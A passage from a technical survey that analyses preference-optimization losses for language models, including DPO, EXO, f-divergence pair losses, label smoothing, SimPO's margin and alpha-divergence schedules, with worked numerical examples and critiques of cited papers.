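$$p_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{g_j}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{r_j}},$$

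and the loss is the f-divergence between them, averaged over prompts and samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:K}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^K q_i\,f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)\right].$$

The reference model's probabilities do not appear in the weights because the sampling already accounts for them. As $K$ grows, the average of $e^{r_j}$ over the samples approaches the tempered target's normalizer, and the average of $e^{g_j}$ approaches the tempered policy's. Then $Kq_i$ approaches $\hat\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $Kp_i$ approaches $\hat\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the loss approaches $D_f(\hat\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\hat\pi^*)$. Han and colleagues prove this limit for f-divergences in general. Ji and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, EXO's gradient approaches that of the reverse KL, and the gradient of a version of DPO with $K$ responses and reward-based labels approaches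 that of the forward KL.

These results hold only as $K$ grows without limit. Han and colleagues cite theirs to call their loss unbiased, but it proves only convergence, and the estimate is generally biased at any finite $K$. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, every $p_i$ is $1/K$, and the reverse-KL loss is the log of the samples' average $e^r$ minus their average reward. The expected log of an average is lower than the log of its expectation, so the loss is too low on average. In the example at $\beta=1$, the true divergence is 0.327, while the expected loss is 0.137 for $K=2$ and 0.228 for $K=4$. For large $K$, the shortfall is about $0.37/K$.

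Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition*, applied the same estimator to diffusion models that generate sequences, and they describe the number of samples as a trade-off between efficiency and bias. When they used it to design stable proteins that fold into a given shape, the median predicted stability was 0.529 with two samples, 0.924 with 10, 1.119 with 25 and 1.061 with 100. They attribute the rise to lower variance. The experiment does not separate variance from bias, but it suggests that two samples are too few when more scored samples are available.

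### Two responses

With $K=2$ the weights reduce to two probabilities. The policy's weight on the chosen response is the model preference probability $s=\sigma(m)$, and the reward's weight on it is $s^*=\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, which is the true preference probability under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for one pair is

$$s^*f\!\left(\frac{s}{s^*}\right)+(1-s^*)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-s}{1-s^*}\right).$$

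This is the f-divergence between two coin flips, one with probability $s$ of heads and the other with probability $s^*$. For the generators considered here, it is zero only when $s=s^*$. If $s=s^*$ for every pair, the implicit rewards have the same differences as the true rewards, and the policy equals the target. Comparing two responses at a time therefore doesn't change the optimum, provided the policy can represent the target and the pairs cover the responses.

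Coverage here requires a chain of comparisons between any two responses. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough to determine all three probabilities, because reward differences add. If C never appears in a comparison, every policy that makes B 1.63 times as probable as A has zero loss at $\beta=1$, whether it gives C 1 percent of the time or 99 percent.

When the policy cannot represent the target, reducing distributions to pairs can considerably change which policy fits best. In the earlier example of two-word answers, suppose the policy must choose each word without seeing the other. The reference model gives all four answers equal probability, "red red" and "blue blue" have reward 4, the two mixed answers have reward 0, and $\beta=1$. The table compares two such policies.

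| Probability of "red" for each word | Matching answers | Reverse KL to the target | Reverse-KL loss on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.98 | 96% | 0.67 | 1.05 |

The full reverse KL has two equally low minima, near 0.02 and 0.98, where the policy nearly always gives one of the two good answers. The pairwise loss, like the forward KL, has its only minimum at 0.50. The full reverse KL weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so a policy that nearly always answers "red red" incurs little loss for ranking "red blue" above "blue blue". The pairwise loss uses pairs sampled from the reference model, where this pair is as common as any other, and penalizes the wrong ranking heavily.

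Ji and colleagues attribute EXO's advantage over DPO to the mode-seeking behavior of the reverse KL. The example shows that this behavior can vanish at $K=2$, even with exact soft labels. Their explanation applies better to EXO with many sampled responses than to EXO trained on pairs.

### Hard labels

Without rewards, $s^*$ is unknown. Ji and colleagues and Han and colleagues both replace it with $1-\varepsilon$, and they set $\varepsilon=0.001$ in their pairwise experiments:

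$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{s}{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Smoothing the labels keeps the loss finite. If the labels were exactly 1 and 0, the reverse KL would be infinite for any policy that gave the rejected response some chance of winning.

This step can move the optimum. The loss for a single record is lowest at $s=1-\varepsilon$, a margin of 6.9, no matter how close the preference is. One record of C beating A therefore pulls the model's preference probability toward 0.999, even though people prefer C with probability 0.881.

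Repeated labels can correct this, but for some divergences the correction is only partial. Suppose many annotators compare C with A, and A wins in 11.9 percent of the records. The forward-KL loss is linear in the label apart from a constant, so averaging it over the records gives the loss for the average label. As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, the minimum of this loss approaches 0.881, the correct value. The losses from other generators are not linear in the label, so their average can have its minimum elsewhere even with unlimited data.

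Two recent analyses of DPO appear to contradict each other on this point. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the RLHF optimum is not a global minimum of the DPO loss, because a policy with a larger margin has a lower loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) states that with unlimited data and exact optimization, DPO and RLHF both reach the optimal policy if the reward and policy classes contain the true solutions. The difference lies in the labels. If the data contain only wins for C over A, raising the margin always lowers the loss. If they contain both outcomes in their true proportions, raising the margin from 2 to 3 increases the average loss from 0.365 to 0.406. Real datasets mostly label each pair once, which is closer to the first situation. Margins then stay moderate because one network must fit many similar prompts with conflicting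 labels, and because training stops early.

### Who wrote the responses

The derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the responses. Suppose they instead come from another distribution $\mu$, such as a mixture of other companies' models, while the labels still reflect the rewards. By the same limit argument, the loss with $K$ samples then approaches the f-divergence between two distributions, one proportional to $\mu\,(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$ and the other to $\mu\,e^{r}$. Because $\mu$ appears in both, they are still equal when the policy reaches the target. Weighted fine-tuning is less robust because changing the source of the data changes its target.

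The claim about which divergence training reduces no longer holds. Errors are now weighted by how often $\mu$ produces a response, and responses it never produces have no weight. If the policy cannot fit the target exactly, training will therefore lead to a different approximation for each dataset.

A more serious problem arises when the chosen and rejected responses have different authors. Say a developer takes every chosen response from a distribution $p_w$ and every rejected one from $p_l$, independently, without comparing them. Given two responses, the odds that the first is the chosen one are the ratio $p_w/p_l$ for the first divided by the same ratio for the second. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, DPO then converges to

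$$\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{p_w}{p_l}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

a distribution that does not depend on the reward. In the example at $\beta=1$, if chosen responses come from the reference model and rejected ones are uniform over A, B and C, the result is 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. A becomes the most probable answer although its reward is the lowest.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the distribution of rejected responses that would make such a dataset lead to the right target. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the rejected ones must follow $\pi_l\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$. In the example, this means 78 percent A, 17 percent B and 4 percent C. A developer would need to know the target to generate these responses, so the formula is mainly useful for checking how far a given dataset is from the ideal.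 In a synthetic test built to satisfy the formula, DPO converged to the target, as the theory predicts.

When no separate fine-tuning data from the same domain exist, Ji and colleagues try to narrow the mismatch by fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's chosen responses. This makes the chosen responses more typical of the reference model, but the rejected ones may remain unusual. In some experiments, Han and colleagues used datasets with newly generated pairs, for which the starting model wrote the responses and a reward model picked the winners. This is closer to what the derivation assumes.

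### Does DPO minimize the forward KL?

Ji and colleagues conclude that DPO minimizes the forward KL. Their proof is for a version with $K$ responses and reward-based labels, in the limit as $K$ goes to infinity. With tempering, the KL is between the tempered distributions. They note that this version becomes ordinary DPO when $K$ is two and the labels are hard, but the proof does not cover that case.

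According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry data minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence is between the true preference probabilities for the pair and those the policy implies, and its weight is the pair's frequency in the dataset. The paper calls this a reverse KL, but the true distribution comes first, so it is a forward KL in the terms used here. However, it compares preference probabilities within pairs, not distributions over responses. If the policy can express the true reward, the sum is zero at the target and the distinction does not matter. Otherwise DPO's statistical model is misspecified, meaning that no available policy fits the data, and the result depends on how often each pair occurs.

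Gopalan and colleagues' example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference model. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, in that order. Raising the probability of the middle response therefore lowers that of the best one. They analyze the case of large $\beta$. The table gives the exact optima at $\beta=1$, derived from the definitions.

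| What training minimizes | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference model) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Reverse KL to the target, as in RLHF | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| Forward KL to the target | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| DPO loss, all pairs equally frequent | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO loss, middle against worst only | 0.09 | 0.85 |

The DPO loss and the forward KL have different optima even when all pairs are equally frequent, as they would be if drawn independently from this reference model. So the claim that DPO minimizes the forward KL is false for pairs.

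The last row shows the failure that Gopalan and colleagues emphasize. To fit the comparisons of middle with worst, the policy must raise the middle response's probability, and the average reward falls below that of the reference model. This happens even though the labels are plentiful and correct, and the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. The failure requires a lopsided dataset. When the other two pairs are equally common, it occurs only if the middle–worst pair is more than about 3.6 times as frequent as each of them.

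Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. Near the reference model, some changes to the reward do not affect which policy RLHF selects, and a penalty steers the corrections toward such changes. In the example, the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are the sum of two parts. The policy can express the first part, 0.5, −0.5 and 0, but not the second, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which does not affect the RLHF solution when $\beta$ is large. The correction absorbs the second part, so the policy can fit the first regardless of how often each pair appears.

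In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. The corrections could also absorb label noise, so the large gain does not establish that misspecification limited DPO's accuracy.

### Defining the target by the preferences

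A different route starts from the pairs and defines the target through them. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML that now has the title *Beyond RLHF* (2025), assume that an ideal language model $\pi^*$ exists and that its probabilities for two responses set the odds that people prefer one to the other:

$$\frac{p(a\succ b\mid x)}{p(b\succ a\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

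The exponent $\gamma>0$ sets how strongly a difference in probability affects the preference. This definition uses no reward or reference model. Maximum likelihood gives the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi(a^-\mid x)}\big)$, where $a^+$ is the chosen response and $a^-$ the rejected one. This is DPO's loss without the reference model, which appears only in an optional KL penalty. Yun and colleagues also propose two methods that first fit a reward model. One trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's preference probabilities. The other minimizes the reverse KL to the estimated target, which amounts to RLHF with an entropy bonus.

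For all three methods, they prove that the forward KL from the target to the learned policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The bound for the likelihood method also grows with a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the distribution that produced the responses represents those the target favors. They keep that distribution separate from the reference model, so they do not need the sampling assumption behind EXO and f-PO. These guarantees justify connecting training on pairs to the forward KL, as a bound on the final policy's error. But the proofs require that the network can represent the target, which Ji and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues doubt.

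The two routes also lead to different targets. In the example with $\gamma=1$, the ideal model is the reward-tilted target for a uniform reference model, and it gives C a probability of 0.67. With the actual reference model and $\beta=1$, the target gives C a probability of 0.53. Both targets reproduce the preferences exactly, so we cannot choose between them from comparisons alone.

Yun and colleagues argue for their definition from a dilemma in RLHF. A regularizer should fade as data accumulate, but if $\beta$ goes to zero the policy becomes deterministic. This objection has force if $\beta$ only guards against limited data, but much less if the reference model is a prior that is part of the goal's definition, as in the Bayesian reading by Korbak, Perez and Buckley.

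Their definition has its own problem with length. Any language model gives a long response a far lower total probability than a short one. Suppose two equally good responses have 100 and 200 tokens, and the ideal model's log-probability averages −1 per token. Even with $\gamma=0.1$, the formula implies that people choose the shorter one more than 99.99 percent of the time. DPO's ratio to the reference model removes most of this effect, because the reference model also gives the longer response a lower probability.

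Won and colleagues compared the two assumptions on real instruction-following data by training models with either the policy's log-ratio to the reference model or its log-probability alone. They concluded that the log-ratio explains the preferences better. They based this on the trained models' performance, which is more direct evidence that the log-ratio works as a training signal than that it describes how people choose.

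## The loss that each divergence produces

With smoothed hard labels, the loss on a pair depends only on the model preference probability $s$:

$$L(s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{s}{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Each generator gives a different loss. For a single preference pair, these losses all have their minimum at the same point, but the size of their gradients differs when the pair has not yet reached it. The choice of generator therefore affects which pairs most influence the policy.

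### The losses in closed form

The forward KL has the generator $-\log u$, which gives

$$L=-(1-\varepsilon)\log s-\varepsilon\log(1-s)+\text{constant}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, the constant vanishes, leaving $-\log s$, which is the DPO loss. Keeping $\varepsilon$ gives DPO with smoothed labels.

The reverse KL, with generator $u\log u$, gives the loss that Ji and colleagues use for EXO on pairs:

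$$L=s\log\frac{s}{1-\varepsilon}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, $(1-s)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ grows without bound, but the loss divided by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ converges to $1-s$. The convergence is slow because the loss differs from $(1-s)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mainly by the entropy of a coin flip with probability $s$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $s=0.5$, that entropy is still a fifth of $(1-s)\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

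For the Jensen–Shannon generator, the first term of the loss tends to $f(s)$. In the second term the argument $(1-s)/\varepsilon$ becomes very large, and for large $v$ the generator grows like $v\log 2$. The limit is

$$s\log s-(1+s)\log\frac{1+s}{2}+(1-s)\log 2.$$

It falls from $2\log 2=1.386$ at $s=0$ to zero at $s=1$, whereas the DPO loss is infinite at $s=0$.

With the alpha generator, the linear terms of the two parts add up to a constant, which leaves

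$$L=\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha}s^{1-\alpha}-\varepsilon^{\alpha}(1-s)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1-s^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The limit is a poor guide when $\alpha$ is small. Han and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ in their experiments on the choice of divergence, and $0.001^{0.1}$ is 0.50, so the term that should have vanished keeps half its size. Getting it down to 0.01 would take an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-20}$.

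The squared Hellinger generator is half the alpha generator at $\alpha=0.5$, and its loss tends to $2-2\sqrt{s}$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two KLs, so its loss is smoothed DPO plus EXO and, like EXO, diverges as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) summarizes the f-PO pair loss as $f(\sigma(m))$, which leaves out the second term. For the reverse KL, this loss would be $s\log s$, which is minimized at $s\approx0.37$, where the policy still favors the rejected response. Some divergences therefore need the second term, even though its label weight is only $\varepsilon$.

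### How hard each loss pushes a pair

Gradient descent changes the policy by the slope of the loss with respect to the margin $m$, multiplied by the gradient of the margin itself. The size of that slope is the pair's weight. Since $s=\sigma(m)$ has slope $s(1-s)$, the weight for any generator is

$$w=s(1-s)\left[f'\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}\right)-f'\!\left(\frac{s}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\right].$$

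| Divergence | Weight | Weight at $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (DPO) | $1-s$ | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $s(1-s)\log\frac{1+s}{s}$ | 0.27 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\sqrt{s}\,(1-s)$ | 0.35 |
| Alpha | $s^{1-\alpha}(1-s)/\alpha$ | 2.68 at $\alpha=0.1$ |
| Reverse KL (EXO) | $s(1-s)\left(\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}-m\right)$ | 1.73 at $\varepsilon=0.001$ |

The first four rows are limits as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. In the EXO row, the bracket is the distance from the current margin to the optimal one.

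A badly misordered pair has a large negative margin and an $s$ close to zero, so the factor $s(1-s)$ removes almost all of the weight unless $f'$ grows fast enough to compensate. The forward KL has $f'(u)=-1/u$, which cancels the factor $s$, so the weight approaches its maximum of one. For the reverse KL, $f'$ grows only like $\log(1/s)$, too slowly to offset the factor $s$. The alpha family lies between them because its $f'$ grows like $s^{-\alpha}$.

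The next table gives the weights at five margins. The alpha and EXO rows use $\varepsilon=0.001$, as in the experiments, and so does Jeffreys.

| Loss | $m=-5$ | $m=-2$ | $m=0$ | $m=2$ | $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.08 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| EXO | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 0.52 | 0.013 |
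| Jeffreys | 1.07 | 1.81 | 2.23 | 0.63 | 0.018 |

Relative to an undecided pair, a pair at a margin of −5 gets twice the weight under DPO, about a twentieth under EXO, and about an eighth under Jensen–Shannon. The Jeffreys loss includes the DPO loss as a term, so its weight stays at about one however negative the margin becomes. In the small-$\varepsilon$ limit, the weight of the alpha loss peaks at a margin of $\log(1-\alpha)$, which is −0.1 for $\alpha=0.1$ and −2.3 for $\alpha=0.9$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the peak moves to minus infinity and the loss approaches DPO's.

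The alpha row is also close to a scaled copy of the EXO row, with values 77 to 96 percent as large. When used as a loss on pairs, the setting that Han and colleagues found best in their comparison of divergences is therefore nearly equivalent to EXO with a smaller step.

Ji and colleagues write EXO's gradient in a form that explains the small weight. With $K$ responses, the coefficient on response $k$ is $p_k$ times the difference between the overall KL and $\log(p_k/q_k)$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the normalized weights that the policy and the reward give that response. For two responses, this reduces to the expression in the table. Because of the factor $p_k$, a chosen response contributes almost nothing to the gradient when the policy gives it almost no weight relative to the rejected one. A reverse-KL fit can likewise leave out a whole mode of its target.

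The differences between these losses matter only once training is under way. Under any loss, a single pair pushes the parameters along the gradient of its own margin, as Kim and colleagues note for their family of losses. The loss affects the direction of a batch update only through the relative weights of the pairs. With a reference model in the margin, every pair starts at $m=0$, so the first full-batch gradient has the same direction under every loss above and differs only in length. Misordered pairs appear later, when updates made for other pairs push their margins below zero.

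### Step size and learning rate

At the start, EXO's gradient is 3.5 times as large as DPO's, and the Jensen–Shannon gradient is about half as large as DPO's. Under plain gradient descent with equal learning rates, the step sizes would have the same proportions. EXO's scale also depends on the smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the starting weight to 3.45, and raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 reduces the weight to 0.55, close to DPO's.

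Ji and colleagues trained DPO and EXO with the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and kept the other hyperparameters equal to make the comparison fair. They used the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in the loss largely cancels. Their comparison is therefore fairer than the starting weights suggest. But the ratio of EXO's weight to DPO's varies with the margin. It is 4.3 at a margin of 2, 1.9 at a margin of 5 and less than 0.1 at a margin of −5. No single learning rate can compensate for that variation, and the rate that suits one loss need not suit the other. Tuning the rate separately for each loss gives a more informative comparison than holding it fixed.

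Kim and colleagues ran into the same problem with scale. Their method, Bregman preference optimization, fits the odds $R=e^{-m}$ that the policy gives to the rejected response. For one group of their losses, with a parameter $\lambda$, the weight is $(\lambda+1)(R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda})$. They object that the factor $\lambda+1$ enlarges the gradient without adding learning signal, so they divide it out along with a further constant. A constant of 4 makes the starting weight 0.5 for every $\lambda$, the same as DPO's. This helps with the first steps, but later updates depend on how the weight changes with the margin. For $\lambda=1$, the rescaled weight is 13.7 at a margin of −2, where DPO's is 0.88.

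### Wrong labels and hard pairs

The alpha loss was already in use for image classification. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. With two classes and $q=1-\alpha$, this is $\alpha$ times the small-$\varepsilon$ alpha loss. As $q$ goes to 0, the generalized loss becomes cross-entropy, the counterpart of DPO. At $q=1$ it is $1-p$, which is the mean absolute error up to a factor of two and also the limit of the rescaled EXO loss. Results on generalized cross-entropy therefore apply, with some care, to preference pairs.

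A large $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to randomly flipped labels because $L(s)+L(1-s)$ is then nearly constant. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss on a pair is $(1-\eta)L(s)+\eta L(1-s)$. When $L(s)+L(1-s)$ equals a constant $C$, this becomes $(1-2\eta)L(s)+\eta C$. The flips then only rescale the loss and add a constant, so its minimum stays in place as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The sum is exactly constant for the loss $1-s$, and for $q=0.9$, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.1$, it varies only between 1.03 and 1.11. For cross-entropy the sum has no upper bound, and one label that the policy confidently contradicts can outweigh many that agree with it.

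Unlike a minority image label, a minority preference label may record honest disagreement rather than a mistake. A loss that is robust to wrong labels therefore also discounts sincere minority preferences. In the example with responses A, B and C, 11.9 percent of people prefer A to C. When the policy has reached the target, DPO gives a record of A beating C 7.4 times the weight of a record of C beating A, which exactly offsets its rarity. EXO with $\varepsilon=0.001$ gives it 1.8 times the weight, which is too little to keep the policy at the target.

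The other drawback is slow learning. Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with clean labels. With mean absolute error, the best test accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data was 38.29 percent, while cross-entropy reached 39.92 percent after seven passes. They concluded that mean absolute error is unsuitable for difficult datasets and recommended intermediate values of $q$.

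That result probably overstates the danger for preference pairs. A classifier with 100 classes initially gives the right class a probability of about 0.01, where the mean absolute error has almost no gradient, but a preference pair starts at 0.5, where the gradient of $1-s$ is largest. A small gradient becomes a problem only when a pair has drifted far to the wrong side. If a margin moves at a speed equal to its weight, with no influence from other pairs, it takes 6.0 units of time to go from −5 to 0 under DPO and 14.8 under EXO. If both losses are first scaled to the same starting weight, EXO takes 8.5 times as long as DPO.

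The shape of the loss explains this. A loss is convex in the margin only where its weight falls as the margin rises. The weight of the alpha loss rises until $m=\log(1-\alpha)$, so below that point the loss is nonconvex, and it has a plateau where a pair can stay for a long time. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) attributes the underfitting of existing versions to this nonconvexity and proposes a convex reformulation, which it reports is more accurate and converges faster.

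A loss can also be robust without ignoring misordered examples. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts the mean absolute error with the "unhinged" loss, which is robust because it keeps large gradients on examples the model already classifies correctly. For a preference pair, such a loss is $-m$. It satisfies the symmetry condition, since $-m$ and $m$ add up to zero, and it gives every pair a weight of one. It has no minimum, so something else would have to stop the margins from growing.

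The evidence so far leans against the idea that language models benefit from a strong push on misordered pairs. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which found that DPO rarely corrects pairs ranked wrongly before training, even though its gradient emphasizes misordered pairs. Part of the explanation may be that the gradient depends on the margin, while the ranking compares raw likelihoods. The ranking before training cannot be based on margins, because they are all zero. Suppose $\beta=0.01$, which Liu and colleagues used for one of their models, and the chosen response's log-probability under the reference model is 300 below that of the rejected one. When the margin reaches 2, training has closed 200 of the 300 and DPO's weight has dropped to 0.12, but the likelihoods are still in the wrong order.

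FocalPO replaces the DPO loss with $-s^{\gamma}\log s$, where $\gamma=0.05$. The weight becomes $s^{\gamma}(1-s)(1+\gamma\log s)$, which peaks at a margin of about −2.2, although Liu and colleagues describe it as bell-shaped and highest near zero. A pair at −5 still has a weight of 0.58, more than the 0.47 of a pair at zero. FocalPO therefore departs much less from DPO than EXO or the alpha loss at $\alpha=0.1$ does, but it still did better than DPO on two chat benchmarks.

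They also tested the opposite change, multiplying the DPO loss by $1-s$ to stress misordered pairs, and it did worse than DPO. But the two changes differed in strength. At a margin of 2, the factor $1-s$ cuts the weight from 0.119 to 0.028, while FocalPO only lowers it to 0.118. The poor result could therefore come as much from neglecting correctly ordered pairs as from stressing misordered ones.

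A constructed example in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives another reason to distrust DPO's emphasis. In one pair, the solutions differ in reward by 10, and the policy gives the correct order a probability of 50 percent. In the other, they differ by only 0.01, and the policy gives the correct order a probability of 8 percent. A logistic loss puts a weight of 0.50 on the first pair and 0.92 on the near-tie. Under EXO, the same margins would have weights of 1.73 and 0.66. The problem is smaller with human labels, because annotators would split almost evenly on the near-tie and their opposing labels would partly cancel, leaving an average net weight of 0.43.

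None of these losses distinguishes a wrong label from a hard but correct one, since both appear as a negative margin. Zhang and Sabuncu take the idea furthest with a truncated loss, which is constant, and so has no gradient, wherever the probability of the label is at most some threshold, which they set at 0.5. They warn that this removes too many examples early in training, and they prune repeatedly as training goes on. Every preference pair starts at exactly 0.5, so a policy trained on the truncated loss from the outset would never change. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reaches a gentler version by replacing the KL with the Hölder divergence. It proves that DPO is not robust to flipped labels and that, with the new loss, the influence of a flipped label fades as the label becomes more extreme. The method also uses this property to identify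 records that are probably mislabelled, so that someone can check them.

### Replacing the margin with SimPO's

Everything so far keeps the margin of DPO and changes the function around it. Han and colleagues also tried changing the margin. They took it from SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a method that Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024:

$$\hat m=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma.$$

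Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\gamma$ is a fixed amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Han and colleagues made the change to save the computation of running the reference model and to score responses by their average log-probability per token, which they regard as closer to how models generate text. They used this version for all their main benchmarks because it performed better.

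It also removes the reward-tilted target. If $\gamma$ is zero and the policy reproduces every preference probability exactly, the average log-probability per token of a response must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant. Among responses of $n$ tokens, $\pi$ is then proportional to $e^{nr/\beta}$, which does not depend on the reference model. This is the tilted target for a uniform reference model and a penalty strength of $\beta/n$. With $\beta=2$ and 100 tokens, that strength is 0.02, so a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response about 150 times as probable. Only the small learning rate and the limited number of steps keep the policy near its starting point, because nothing in the loss does.

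Han and colleagues present $\gamma$ as an approximation to $\beta$ times the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. But that difference varies from pair to pair and changes sign when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, whereas $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. As a result, $\sigma(\hat m)$ is no longer a valid preference probability. If two responses have the same average log-probability and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives a probability of 0.27 to whichever one is labeled as chosen, so the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 0.54 instead of 1. The formula for the f-divergence between coin flips can still be evaluated, but the result that connected it to a divergence from the target no longer applies.

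The weights also change. Pairs no longer start at a common value, and $\gamma$ shifts all of them toward the misordered side. Liu and colleagues observe that this shift reduces the extra emphasis on misordered pairs. With $\gamma=1.6$, a pair with equal average log-probabilities already has a weight of 0.83 under SimPO's logistic loss, so a badly misordered pair can have at most 1.2 times that weight. In DPO the corresponding factor is 2.

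Together with this margin, Han and colleagues used $\alpha=0.99$ for three of their four models and 0.925 for the fourth. These values are at the other end of the range from the 0.1 that did best with the reference model. At 0.99 the alpha loss is almost the logistic loss, and for margins between −5 and 0 its weights differ from SimPO's by less than 5 percent. At 0.925 the difference is noticeable. At a margin of −5, the weight is 0.74, compared with 0.99 for SimPO. Any gain over SimPO at $\alpha=0.99$ is therefore more likely to come from small differences in tuning than from the divergence.

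### Changing alpha during training

If a large $\alpha$ helps early in training and a small one helps later, a schedule might combine the two. *APO* (Alpha-Divergence Preference Optimization; Wang, 2025) tested this in online training, where the policy keeps generating new responses. For each prompt, the previous version of the policy generates eight responses and a program scores them. The target is a softmax over the eight standardized scores. The loss is the alpha divergence between this target and the normalized ratios of the new policy to the previous one. For two responses with smoothed labels, this loss would have the same formula as the alpha pair loss, and $\alpha = 1$ again gives forward KL and $\alpha = 0$ reverse KL.

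The argument for starting high is coverage. The gradient weights each response by $(q/p)^{\alpha}$, the ratio of its target weight to its policy weight. When $\alpha$ is near 1, good responses that the policy rarely gives count heavily, at the price of a noisier gradient. When $\alpha$ is small, the policy concentrates on good responses it already gives, which is risky before it has found the best ones. Wang's schedule is

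$$\alpha_t=0.9-0.55\,c_t\,p_t,$$

smoothed over time. The confidence $c_t$ is one minus the normalized entropy of the policy over the eight responses. The improvement $p_t$ measures how far the average reward exceeds its recent running average, and it is zero if the reward has not risen. Multiplying the two keeps $\alpha$ high for a policy that is confident but no longer improving. It also means that $\alpha$ seldom gets near its floor of 0.35. With both signals at 0.5 it is 0.76, and once the reward levels off it drifts back to 0.9. The schedule is less a passage from coverage to concentration than a temporary drop while rewards are rising.

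Wang also tried choosing $\alpha$ so that the weights on the eight responses give an effective sample size of about four. Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, rewarding only correct answers. Both adaptive versions, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.6, a forward-KL version and the established reinforcement-learning method GSPO all finished with average rewards of about 0.6 to 0.7. Adapting $\alpha$ brought no visible gain over fixing it, and Wang concludes that the choice of divergence had limited impact on this task.

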